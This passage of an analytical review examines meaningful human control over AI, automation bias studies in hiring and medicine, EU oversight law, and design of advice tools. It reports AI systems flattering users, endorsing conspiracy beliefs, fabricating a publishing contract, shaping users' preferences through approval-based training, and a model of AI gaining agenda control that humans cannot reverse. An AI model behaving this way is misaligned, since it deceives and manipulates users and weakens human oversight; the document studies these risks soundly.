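Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge critics who call the concept ill-defined, and the phrase "meaningful human control" can indeed be read in several ways. "Meaningful" could describe the control, the human (a radiologist rather than a passer-by), or the parts of life that we want to keep under human control. The human could be the designer, the operator, a regulator or the person affected by the machine. What they control could be the training data, the output or the decision to use a machine at all. A company could advertise that it satisfies one reading while neglecting the others.

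Roff and Moyes would answer that the phrase is deliberately open because where to draw the line is a political choice, and the phrase gives states a place to start. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, concedes that interpretations have diverged and tries to unify them through principles that would apply to any autonomous system. His review of work on weapons, cars and surgery suggests that the concept is easier to use when applied to a particular kind of machine. Researchers have already built a method for automated driving that scores how much control each person involved can exert.

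The different readings are also mostly compatible. The employer, the applicant and the programmer of a hiring system each need some control over different things, and a designer can write down who needs what. So the objection seems weak against a careful design team. It seems stronger against a law or treaty that uses the phrase without saying who must control what, because states can all agree to the phrase without accepting any particular limit.

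### Does somebody have to be watching?

The sharpest practical disagreement is about timing. Peter Asaro argues that control requires a human to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roff and Moyes similarly argue that the laws of war address the people who plan or decide on an attack, so a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. They fear that without this rule, militaries will stretch the word "attack" until a single decision covers a much larger operation.

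Mark Roorda thinks commanders can exercise enough control before a weapon is used by following proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's. Wood develops this position with the example of an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, and can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. He argues that nobody needs to watch it if the people who deploy it set suitable limits. They can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it out at night when farmers are asleep, and programme it to shut down after an hour. On this view, people control the weapon by setting the rules it follows. Wood adds that a rule requiring direct control of every attack would forbid anti-missile defences that militaries already use.

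He also objects to tracking. If he sets his office thermostat and forgets that a visiting colleague falls ill in the cold, the thermostat doesn't respond to his moral reason for a warmer room. He still controls it, and he is at fault. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows for simple machines. They say people can keep control of a car that can't cope with cyclists by giving it a separate lane, which is close to what Wood recommends for his anti-tank weapon. They also agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt whether today's commanders understand these weapons well enough to set the limits.

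Amoroso and Tamburrini, quoted in the slides *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021), propose a compromise in which all weapons would have low autonomy by default, except for uses on a list that states had agreed on.

Wood seems right that live supervision isn't always necessary, and the "fire" button shows that it isn't always very useful. But limits set beforehand protect people only while the assumptions behind them hold. Wood assumes that users act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Roff and Moyes note that outcomes are harder to predict when a weapon operates for longer or over a wider area. The need for supervision therefore depends on how much can change between the human decision and its effect, and on whether a supervisor could notice the change in time.

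By that standard, different brain devices need different forms of control. The user of a speech decoder can check each sentence it produces. A closed-loop stimulator adjusts its current too often for anyone to approve each change, so control has to come mainly from limits that a clinician sets in advance and reviews. This works only if, among other things, the patient can tell the clinician what she wants from the device.

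### When the machine changes the reasons

Advice and brain stimulation can change what a person wants, whereas a missile that hits the wrong target doesn't make its commander want to hit it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not write about machines that manipulate their own controllers, and their account has a gap when extended to such machines.

Tracking compares what a machine does with what people have reason to want. A mismatch can disappear because the machine adapts to the person or because the person adapts to the machine. Suppose a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, and someone connects it to a heater that keeps the room at 20. The reading will always be correct, but the thermometer isn't measuring the room's temperature.

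The stuck thermometer would fail a strict test, because it would still read 20 if the room were colder. The problem is harder to detect in a machine that shapes the preferences it follows. If Ruth's AI adviser spent months mentioning only the treatments that are easiest to arrange, she might come to prefer them. The adviser would book those treatments when she asked, and would book others if she asked for them instead, so it would meet the tracking condition every time. But she would no longer want the treatments that would test whether it follows her wishes. A stimulator could also shape the preferences it follows if a clinician adjusts it each month according to whether Ruth likes the current setting, because the setting affects her answer.

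Both main accounts require a machine to adjust when its user changes her mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want it to accommodate her new reasons, and Roff and Moyes want it to realign with her new goal. Neither account addresses what changed her mind, which is understandable when the machine is a weapon.

Tracing doesn't protect people from manipulation either. A company could understand exactly how its AI adviser shifts people's preferences and accept full responsibility for it. Tracing adapts the ownership requirement in Fischer and Ravizza's original theory, which excludes manipulation by requiring that the mechanism behind an action be the person's own. The new version requires that at least one human understand the machine and answer for it. It can cover a long chain of designers and users, but it no longer protects the particular person whose reasons the machine follows.

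Wood comes close to this problem when he turns from weapons to systems that recommend targets. He argues that a recommendation that arrives before deliberation taints it, and that people who trust the system more than themselves hand over their will. His worry is mainly about deference, but Ruth might defer to no one, think hard, decide sincerely and still be reasoning from preferences that the machine gave her.

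Forbidding machines to change anyone's reasons would be too strict. Good advice changes people's reasons by supplying facts, and a treatment for depression that left Ruth's outlook unchanged would have failed. We also can't simply judge the machine by the reasons she had before she used it, because then she could never learn anything from it, and her depression would determine how we judged her drug.

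Under a more promising condition, a user controls a machine that can change her reasons only if she can find out how it changed them and can reject the change when the machine isn't influencing her judgement. The first requirement resembles Christman's, that a person would not resist the way her desire developed. The second is needed because approval given under the machine's influence proves little, as with Ruth's stimulator. The user's viewpoint can be shaped by other influences, as everyone's is, provided this machine did not supply it.

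This is feasible with an adviser. Ruth can write down what matters to her before she consults it, and later compare her choices with the list or ask someone who hasn't used the system for their opinion. An engineer can also check what the developers trained the adviser to achieve. If training rewards it whenever users accept its suggestions, it may be rewarded for changing the users as much as for serving them.

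The condition is much harder to meet with a stimulator. Her doctor could ask her about the drug at more than one setting, where that is safe, and compare her answers with what she wrote before the implant. If they agree, the device's effect on her mood matters little. If they differ, the comparison can't settle which answer is hers, because no setting is neutral, since lowering the current may bring the depression back. But the difference gives her doctor a reason to postpone any choice she couldn't later undo.

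## Does the person with the final say over AI advice still decide?

Organisations that use AI to advise on decisions often let a person make the final decision. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The reviewer has authority over each decision, but her power over the outcome depends on what she does with the advice.

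### A hundred approved cases

Suppose an insurance officer called Maya has to decide whether each of 100 claims is genuine, and an AI system shows her its answer first. The system is right in 80 cases.

| | System right (80 cases) | System wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Maya follows it | 76 right decisions | 16 wrong decisions |
| Maya overrides it | 4 wrong decisions | 4 right decisions |

Maya's *accuracy* is 76 + 4 = 80 out of 100. The system would have scored the same without her, although a human approved every decision.

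*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Maya followed 95% of the right answers and rejected 20% of the wrong ones. A colleague who approves everything unread would follow 100% and reject none, and would also get 80 cases right. Maya can spot some errors, since she is four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. But there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so her overrides introduce as many errors as they correct.

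Her overrides would have a worse effect if the system were more accurate. If it were right in 95 cases and she overrode answers at the same rates, she would change between four and five right answers to wrong ones and correct one error. The number of right answers would fall from 95 to about 91.

*Autonomy* depends on why Maya followed the advice, which none of these figures measures. She may have read every claim, formed her own view and agreed with the system 92 times. She could also, by luck, have produced the same table by clicking "approve" out of habit and overriding eight answers on a whim. Even the colleague who reads nothing might have studied the system's record for a year and concluded that claimants do best when she doesn't override it.

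### Choosing between equal candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how far people follow a biased AI adviser. They recruited 528 people online in the United States and gave them résumés to screen for one of 16 occupations. Each round had five male candidates. Two were white and two were from one other racial group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and these four had equally strong résumés. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural groups.

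Participants had four minutes to pick three people for interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two from one racial group and one from the other. They had no advice in the first round. In the next three rounds, a simulated AI gave balanced, moderately biased or completely biased recommendations, in random order.

Without advice, people filling high-status jobs chose a white majority 49.3% of the time, which rose to 90.4% when the AI recommended only white candidates. When it recommended only non-white candidates, people chose a non-white majority 90.7% of the time. For low-status jobs, they followed the completely biased advice about 85% of the time. Under moderate bias, which the researchers modelled on the behaviour of real language models, people's choices didn't differ significantly from the AI's.

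People who called the recommendations poor were only partly protected from their influence. Advice favouring non-white candidates for high-status jobs still cut the chance that they chose mostly white candidates by 44.6 percentage points. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, see the result as a serious threat to people's ability to make their own decisions. They assume that participants drew on their own beliefs and values when they had no AI. That assumption is questionable because the four résumés were equally good, so participants had little reason to prefer one over another. A participant could sensibly have used the AI to break a tie, and a recruiter comparing unequal candidates might resist it more.

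However, participants didn't know that the tie-breaker was race. Many would presumably have objected if they had known, in which case their choices fail Christman's test, which asks whether someone would accept the way her attitude came about. They also had little chance to find out, because each person saw only one completely biased round, and a single recommendation of two white men doesn't look biased. A reviewer who approves shortlists one at a time can easily miss a bias that shows up across many of them.

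### Doctors with wrong advice

In medicine there is usually a right answer, so researchers can measure how much bad advice harms decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

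Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The scores include the three cases where both groups got sound advice, so if the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which suggests a larger effect on those who did. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

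*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. Because the researchers deliberately built the readers' trust before giving them wrong suggestions, these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic.

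Other trials are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. They caught most of these, and cardiologists using the model made fewer errors overall. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students using a model diagnosed more accurately than students alone or the model alone. Design also matters. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that reliability cues raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

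The results depend partly on whether the person or the AI is better at the task to begin with. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. Maya's arithmetic shows how this can happen. Most of these experiments predate current chatbots, and as systems improve, the AI will more often be the better of the two.

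### The case for following better advice

If the adviser is usually right, insisting on one's own judgement can be a mistake. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the study included 50 physicians, and the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. If written cases are a fair guide to real ones, patients might have done better had their physicians deferred to the model.

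Deferring needn't mean giving up autonomy. People defer to pilots and tax advisers without feeling that they have lost control of their lives. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate for someone if following it would help her act on the reasons she already has better than judging for herself would. Suppose Ruth checks that a specialist system's forecasts have been reliable for patients like her, then asks it how likely her drug is to slow her disease. She accepts its figure without redoing the analysis. She has used her own judgement to decide whether to trust the system, and she would stop trusting it if its record got worse. Her deference meets both the endorsement test and the reasons test.

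It would be different if she asked the system whether to keep taking the drug. The answer depends on how much several days of sickness each month matter to her, and the system has no better record of judging that than she does. It could still help by asking her questions. But if she adopts its answer because its forecasts are good, she is trusting it on a question where it hasn't proved reliable.

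In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) thinks this problem is common in major life choices, because people often make them before they know what they want. Someone choosing a career can't judge advice by whether it serves her goals if the advice is helping to form them. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between *opting*, in which a person confronts a momentous choice as her own, and *drifting*, in which she ends up in a future through inertia. If an AI system gives someone a ranked list of careers with a probability of success beside each, she may drift into the top one while everyone, including her, thinks she opted for it.

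Ji's argument supports caution about this sort of decision, not about deference in general. Parents and teachers also shape children's goals. Still, the argument limits Raz's defence, which works best when a person already has her reasons and the adviser knows better how to act on them.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A person's deference to AI may be autonomous at first but become less so if they lose the ability to tell when to stop deferring. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss in doctors who examine the bowel with a camera (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). Some clinics use AI that points out adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after they began using it regularly.

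According to HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% of unaided examinations afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the loss could be small or very serious.

The study was observational, and the two periods involved different patients. This matters because being 60 or older more than tripled the odds of a finding. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, AI exposure was still associated with 31% lower odds, but they could not adjust for everything that changed between the periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. An editorial on a different colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*,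 finds a "reassuring signal" in the opposite direction. The evidence justifies checking doctors' unaided skill, but it doesn't establish that AI generally erodes it.

Losing a skill isn't always a loss of autonomy either. Most sailors can't navigate by the stars now, but satellite navigation still gets them where they want to go. The colonoscopy result is more worrying because hospitals count on the doctor to notice what the AI misses. If she notices less on her own, she becomes a weaker check on the AI even though she still has the final say over the diagnosis.

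### Advice in private life

Unlike hiring and diagnosis, asking a chatbot about your marriage involves no supervisors or records, and until recently there was little evidence on how much of their judgement people hand over when they do it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

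Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, as when a user delegates moral judgements to the AI or asks it to script a personal decision. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health, but in under 1% of those on software.

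Distortion came more often from the AI agreeing too readily with what users already believed than from invented facts. It told some users who suspected a conspiracy that they were right. Other users had it write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending. Some who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Ji recounts a case in which another company's chatbot praised a Guangdong security guard's poems for months, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract for him, and sent him to a meeting that didn't exist.

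Signs of actual harm were rarer than signs of potential harm. Sharma and colleagues found evidence in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% that they had acted against their values. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking advice may never go back to tell the chatbot.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more approval than average. People may like being told what to do, or being told they are right. Either way, a company that trains its models on users' approval could end up rewarding the behaviour that most weakens users' judgement. In separate feedback data, the share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed.

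Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so a developer was studying its own product and using its own models to do the rating. The findings are unflattering to the company, which makes deliberate bias in its favour less likely, but outsiders can't check the private transcripts. The validation is also loose. The model's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, rating a moderate case as mild would still fall within that margin. The ranking of topics is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

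Sharma and colleagues don't count deference in itself as disempowerment. A user who asks the AI to draft a difficult letter, reads it and finds that it says what she means has lost no autonomy. But her transcript may look much like that of a user who sends the letter without thinking, so the study can measure the potential for disempowerment much better than actual loss of autonomy.

### What European law asks of the human

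Two European laws rely on human involvement to protect people from automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

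An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by adding a human who approves everything. European regulators have said that token review doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It is less clear how this applies to a recruiter who reads the résumés, thinks about them and agrees with the AI 90% of the time.

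Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many hiring tools. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
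- stop the system safely

The Act separately requires organisations that use such a system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

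Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy, doubts that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight required of them. He also argued that the policies give assurance that someone will catch the errors, which legitimises systems that governments perhaps shouldn't use at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before relying on it.

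The experiments support his first objection, which is a problem for defenders of Article 14. The Pakistani physicians knew about the weaknesses of language models and were free to ignore the advice, yet the planted errors still misled them. But the cardiologists caught most of their model's fabrications, so people can sometimes oversee AI. Whether they can depends on the task, the person and the system, which is a good argument for Green's demand to test each combination first. Article 14's word "effectively" could support such a test, if regulators and courts read it as a requirement to show that oversight works rather than to provide a button.

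Ji adds that the debate about oversight usually centres on the professional who uses the system. A rejected applicant may care less about the recruiter's independence than about being able to question how the system described him. Article 22's right to contest a decision comes closer to addressing this concern than Article 14 does, but it helps only people who learn that a machine was involved.

### Many small delegations

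People can end up with little control even if each decision to defer to AI is sensible. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research institute RAND, writes in its 2026 publication *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that thousands or millions of reasonable decisions to delegate could add up to a situation where "no human is really deciding anything".

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to make this worry measurable. Their basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive after losing any member. On a five-person hospital board that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

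Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They identify three ways in which AI can shift these measures:

1. *Human disenfranchisement* removes people from the decision. If the hospital cuts its board from five people to three because software now does much of the work, two people can settle everything.
2. *AI enfranchisement* gives AI systems a part in it. If two of the five seats go to AI systems, only one of the ten minimal trios is entirely human.
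3. *Agenda control* leaves the votes alone and changes the options. Five humans may still vote on every proposal, but if an AI system draws up the list, they can't choose what it left out.

Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle, because people don't know about options they were never shown. Agenda control is the same problem Ruth had when the chatbot omitted the lower dose, but at the scale of an institution.

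The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, so nobody outside that group can settle anything without it. A human dictatorship would also fit this definition, so showing that AI has taken control requires looking at who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse such a state if AI systems were in charge. The systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated.

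Moon and Boudreaux show how to measure a loss of collective control, but they don't show that one is under way. Researchers at MIT use an economic model to suggest how one could happen. People who get good answers from AI put less effort into learning, and their learning also maintains the knowledge that everyone shares. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave society better off, but very accurate AI does net harm, because each person gains from the answers while the shared stock of knowledge shrinks. The size of the effect depends on how much public knowledge comes from individual effort, which has to be assumed in a model.

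Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks each system handles. The override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers improve decisions. Maya overrode eight answers in 100 without improving accuracy, while someone whose eight overrides all corrected errors would raise it to 88%. A falling rate could mean that reviewers have stopped thinking or that the system has improved. To tell which, an organisation has to plant known errors among the cases or independently check a sample of decisions.

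Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. They recommend regular checks on whether an organisation could return a task to people. These checks need to measure what staff can still do without the AI, as Budzyń and colleagues did for colonoscopy.

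## Which kinds of AI assistance leave the judgement with the person?

Maya, the insurance officer, saw the system's answer before she had formed her own. Designers can change that order, what the system shows her, and which parts of the work she does herself.

Researchers have long graded automation by who decides and who acts. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, use a scale with five levels:

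1. The person decides and acts without AI.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the person decides and does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only after the person approves it.
4. AI decides and acts unless the person vetoes it.
5. AI decides and acts alone.

They used the scale to classify what 448 software developers at Microsoft wrote about where they did and didn't want AI. Most accepted AI producing work under their oversight. Developers who identified with a task were less willing to let AI decide, and those who felt accountable for it were less willing to let AI act for them. They were more willing to hand over the decision when a task was demanding. If patients are like developers in this respect, Ruth would be less willing to let AI decide about her drug because the choice is personal, but more willing because it is exhausting.

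The scale is too coarse to compare kinds of advice. Maya is at the second level, and so is a colleague who studies every claim before looking at the system's answer. The designs below differ in what they leave the person to do.

| Design | What the AI system supplies | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommendation | An answer, often with reasons | Accepts or rejects it |
| Answer first | An answer, once the person has given hers | Forms a view, then compares |
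| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against each option | Weighs the evidence and chooses |
| Devil's advocate | The case against the favoured option | Defends or revises her view |
| Socratic assistant | Questions | Supplies the values and the reasoning |
| Preference predictor | An estimate of what she would choose | Nothing, unless she set it up beforehand |

### Autonomy by design

Buijsman and colleagues want to protect two abilities in any field where people use AI advice. These are *skilled competence*, which means making informed judgements in that field, and *authentic value-formation*, which means forming values in it that are really one's own.

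They first argue that people do badly when their main job is to correct a machine doing the same task, because its errors are rare and hard to see. They cite a study of consultants in which the quality of problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft. They would rather give people a whole task of their own. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram separately, in place of the usual two radiologists, and a flag from either sent the patient for more tests. Screening became more efficient and more sensitive, and the radiologist kept reading scans without help.

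This arrangement protects the radiologist's skill, but it doesn't give her the final say, because the AI can refer a patient she would have sent home. That seems acceptable for a screening test, where a wrong referral leads to a second look, but it would be much less acceptable for Ruth's drug.

The way people and language models divide roles can also change the model's output. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) identified 17 patterns for dividing these roles in 113 papers on decision-making, and found this effect when they tried the patterns on real clinical cases.

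The second protection is a *defeater*, a piece of information that gives the user a reason to doubt the output. For example, a system can warn a doctor that a patient is unlike the people in its training data. A defeater can also point to a fact that the system doesn't take into account. NarxCare estimates whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted, using their whole history of buying medication, which can include painkillers for a pet. If the screen highlighted prescriptions from vets, the doctor could discount them. The doctor also has to be free to act on that information. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk being labelled "overprescribers" and even losing their licences, so many will presumably follow its advice even when the screen highlights a reason to doubt it.

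Support for reflection is meant to protect people's values. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which a language model with a hidden bias helped people write about whether social media is good for society. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards shifted towards the model's side. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched their own view, and 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues recommend *positive friction*, a deliberate interruption that makes people notice what they are doing. Researchers have proposed it for privacy settings, which people otherwise click through. A writing assistant could similarly ask users to state their own view in a sentence before it suggests any text.

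Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to adapt to each user's values, so that people don't have to adapt to the system. This would help people whose culture a model represents poorly. Too much adaptation, however, would produce an adviser that agrees with everything. Such agreement was the way Claude most often distorted users' view of reality in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. The framework is still mostly an argument, and Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that defeaters and friction need testing.

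### Answering before seeing the advice

Doctors and pilots use *cognitive forcing functions*, steps such as checklists that interrupt quick judgement and make people think analytically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives other examples, including a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In the ordinary designs, a simulated AI's suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. One forcing design made people answer before they saw the suggestion, then let them revise their answer. Another showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and a third made them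 wait 30 seconds for it.

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, although they still followed some and so made errors they would have avoided without AI. People rated the most effective designs worst. Those who like effortful thinking benefited most, so a hospital that adopted such a design might help doctors of that kind and do little for the rest.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that overall performance was no better than with ordinary explanations. This can happen because people who reject more bad advice may also reject more good advice, as in Maya's arithmetic.

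Even so, answering before seeing the AI's advice supports autonomy in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. The person has a view that didn't come from the AI, and any disagreement shows her where to look again. Waiting 30 seconds gives her time to form a view, but no particular reason to. Answering first also leaves a record of her unaided judgement. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a doctor enters a preliminary diagnosis and then sees the AI's, with the differences marked. Her hospital could check her first answers against what turned out to be true to learn whether her own judgement was getting worse.

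### Evidence without a recommendation

Most explainable AI gives an answer and then reasons to accept it, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI* as an alternative in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system may filter out unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the others to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes such a tool for skin cancer, which shows what in an image counts for and against each possible diagnosis.

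Two experiments tested the idea and got different results. Both used the *Brier score*, which is the squared gap between a person's confidence and the true answer (1 or 0), averaged over the questions. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25.

In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), 302 people judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, with no prediction.

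| | Prediction shown | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.267 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The evidence group did slightly better and took no longer. But the researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which made scepticism unusually useful. If the same rates held for a system that was right in 90 cases out of 100, hiding its answer would lead people to reject about two more of its wrong answers and six more of its right ones. The two effects would cancel out for a system that was right about 76% of the time. Above that accuracy, hiding the answer would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

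Kornowicz's model was right for 15 of the 20 people in his sample, which is close to that point, and he found no benefit. His 375 participants each estimated the chance that four people had above-median incomes, using 20 characteristics such as age and education. Those using evaluative AI, who could open evidence for and against, had an average Brier score of 0.230 (lower is better), compared with 0.200 for people without AI and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. The differences weren't statistically significant, but each participant made only four estimates, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. People using evaluative AI took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for those who saw only a recommendation, but didn't report more mental effort.

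People's use of the evidence is more discouraging. Only 63% opened it for all four estimates. When they described how they had decided, they mentioned 1.6 characteristics on average, while people working alone mentioned 3.1. Removing the recommendation doesn't seem to be enough to make people think about the case themselves.

Both experiments used questions that have a right answer. If a system can diagnose a disease reliably, a doctor who hides its answer to make herself think harder may be harming her patient. A patient like Ruth loses much less if the system doesn't advise her on whether a treatment is worth the sickness it causes, because it has no proven record on that question.

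### Opponents and questioners

Since people skim evidence, a more active system might hold their attention better. One option is a devil's advocate that argues against whatever the person or another system favours. Chiang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with groups discussing an AI recommendation. They found signs that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when a language model argued against it, usually without much extra work. But a devil's advocate has to object even when there is no good objection, and a fluent one could talk someone out of a sound decision, so users need to know that it disagrees by design.

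AI that advises on moral questions can also either give answers or provoke thought. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an *artificial moral adviser* in 2018. The user tells it which moral principles she accepts, and it works out what they imply, using far more information than she could gather. Someone who wants to donate to charity might say she cares most about preventing early deaths, and the adviser would compare charities on that basis. Giubilini and Savulescu adapted the idea from the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who is fully informed and impartial. They think their adviser respects autonomy because it works from the user's own principles and she can reject what it recommends.

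Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers replied in 2020 that this leaves the user with too little to do. She supplies principles at the start and receives a verdict at the end, without improving her principles or her reasoning. They propose a Socratic assistant meant to improve her moral reasoning, mainly by asking questions. It might ask the donor what she means by "early", whether she has evidence for a claim about a charity, or how two of her beliefs fit together.

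Lara and Deckers have a point about people who state their principles carelessly or absorbed them from others without examining them. But Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser suits people who have thought hard about their values and lack only facts, for the reason Raz gives: it would help them act on reasons they already have.

Questions can steer people too. "Have you thought about what this would do to your daughter?" can sway someone as much as a recommendation, and it is harder to dispute because it contains no claim. A company could train a Socratic assistant to lead users to a conclusion the company prefers, and they would feel they had reached it themselves.

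There is some evidence that an AI can help people reason by asking questions. In a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, people were better at judging whether a statement was logically sound when the AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it told them the answer. Such a test would be harder to run on moral questions, because a user who changes her mind may have reasoned well or been led by the AI.

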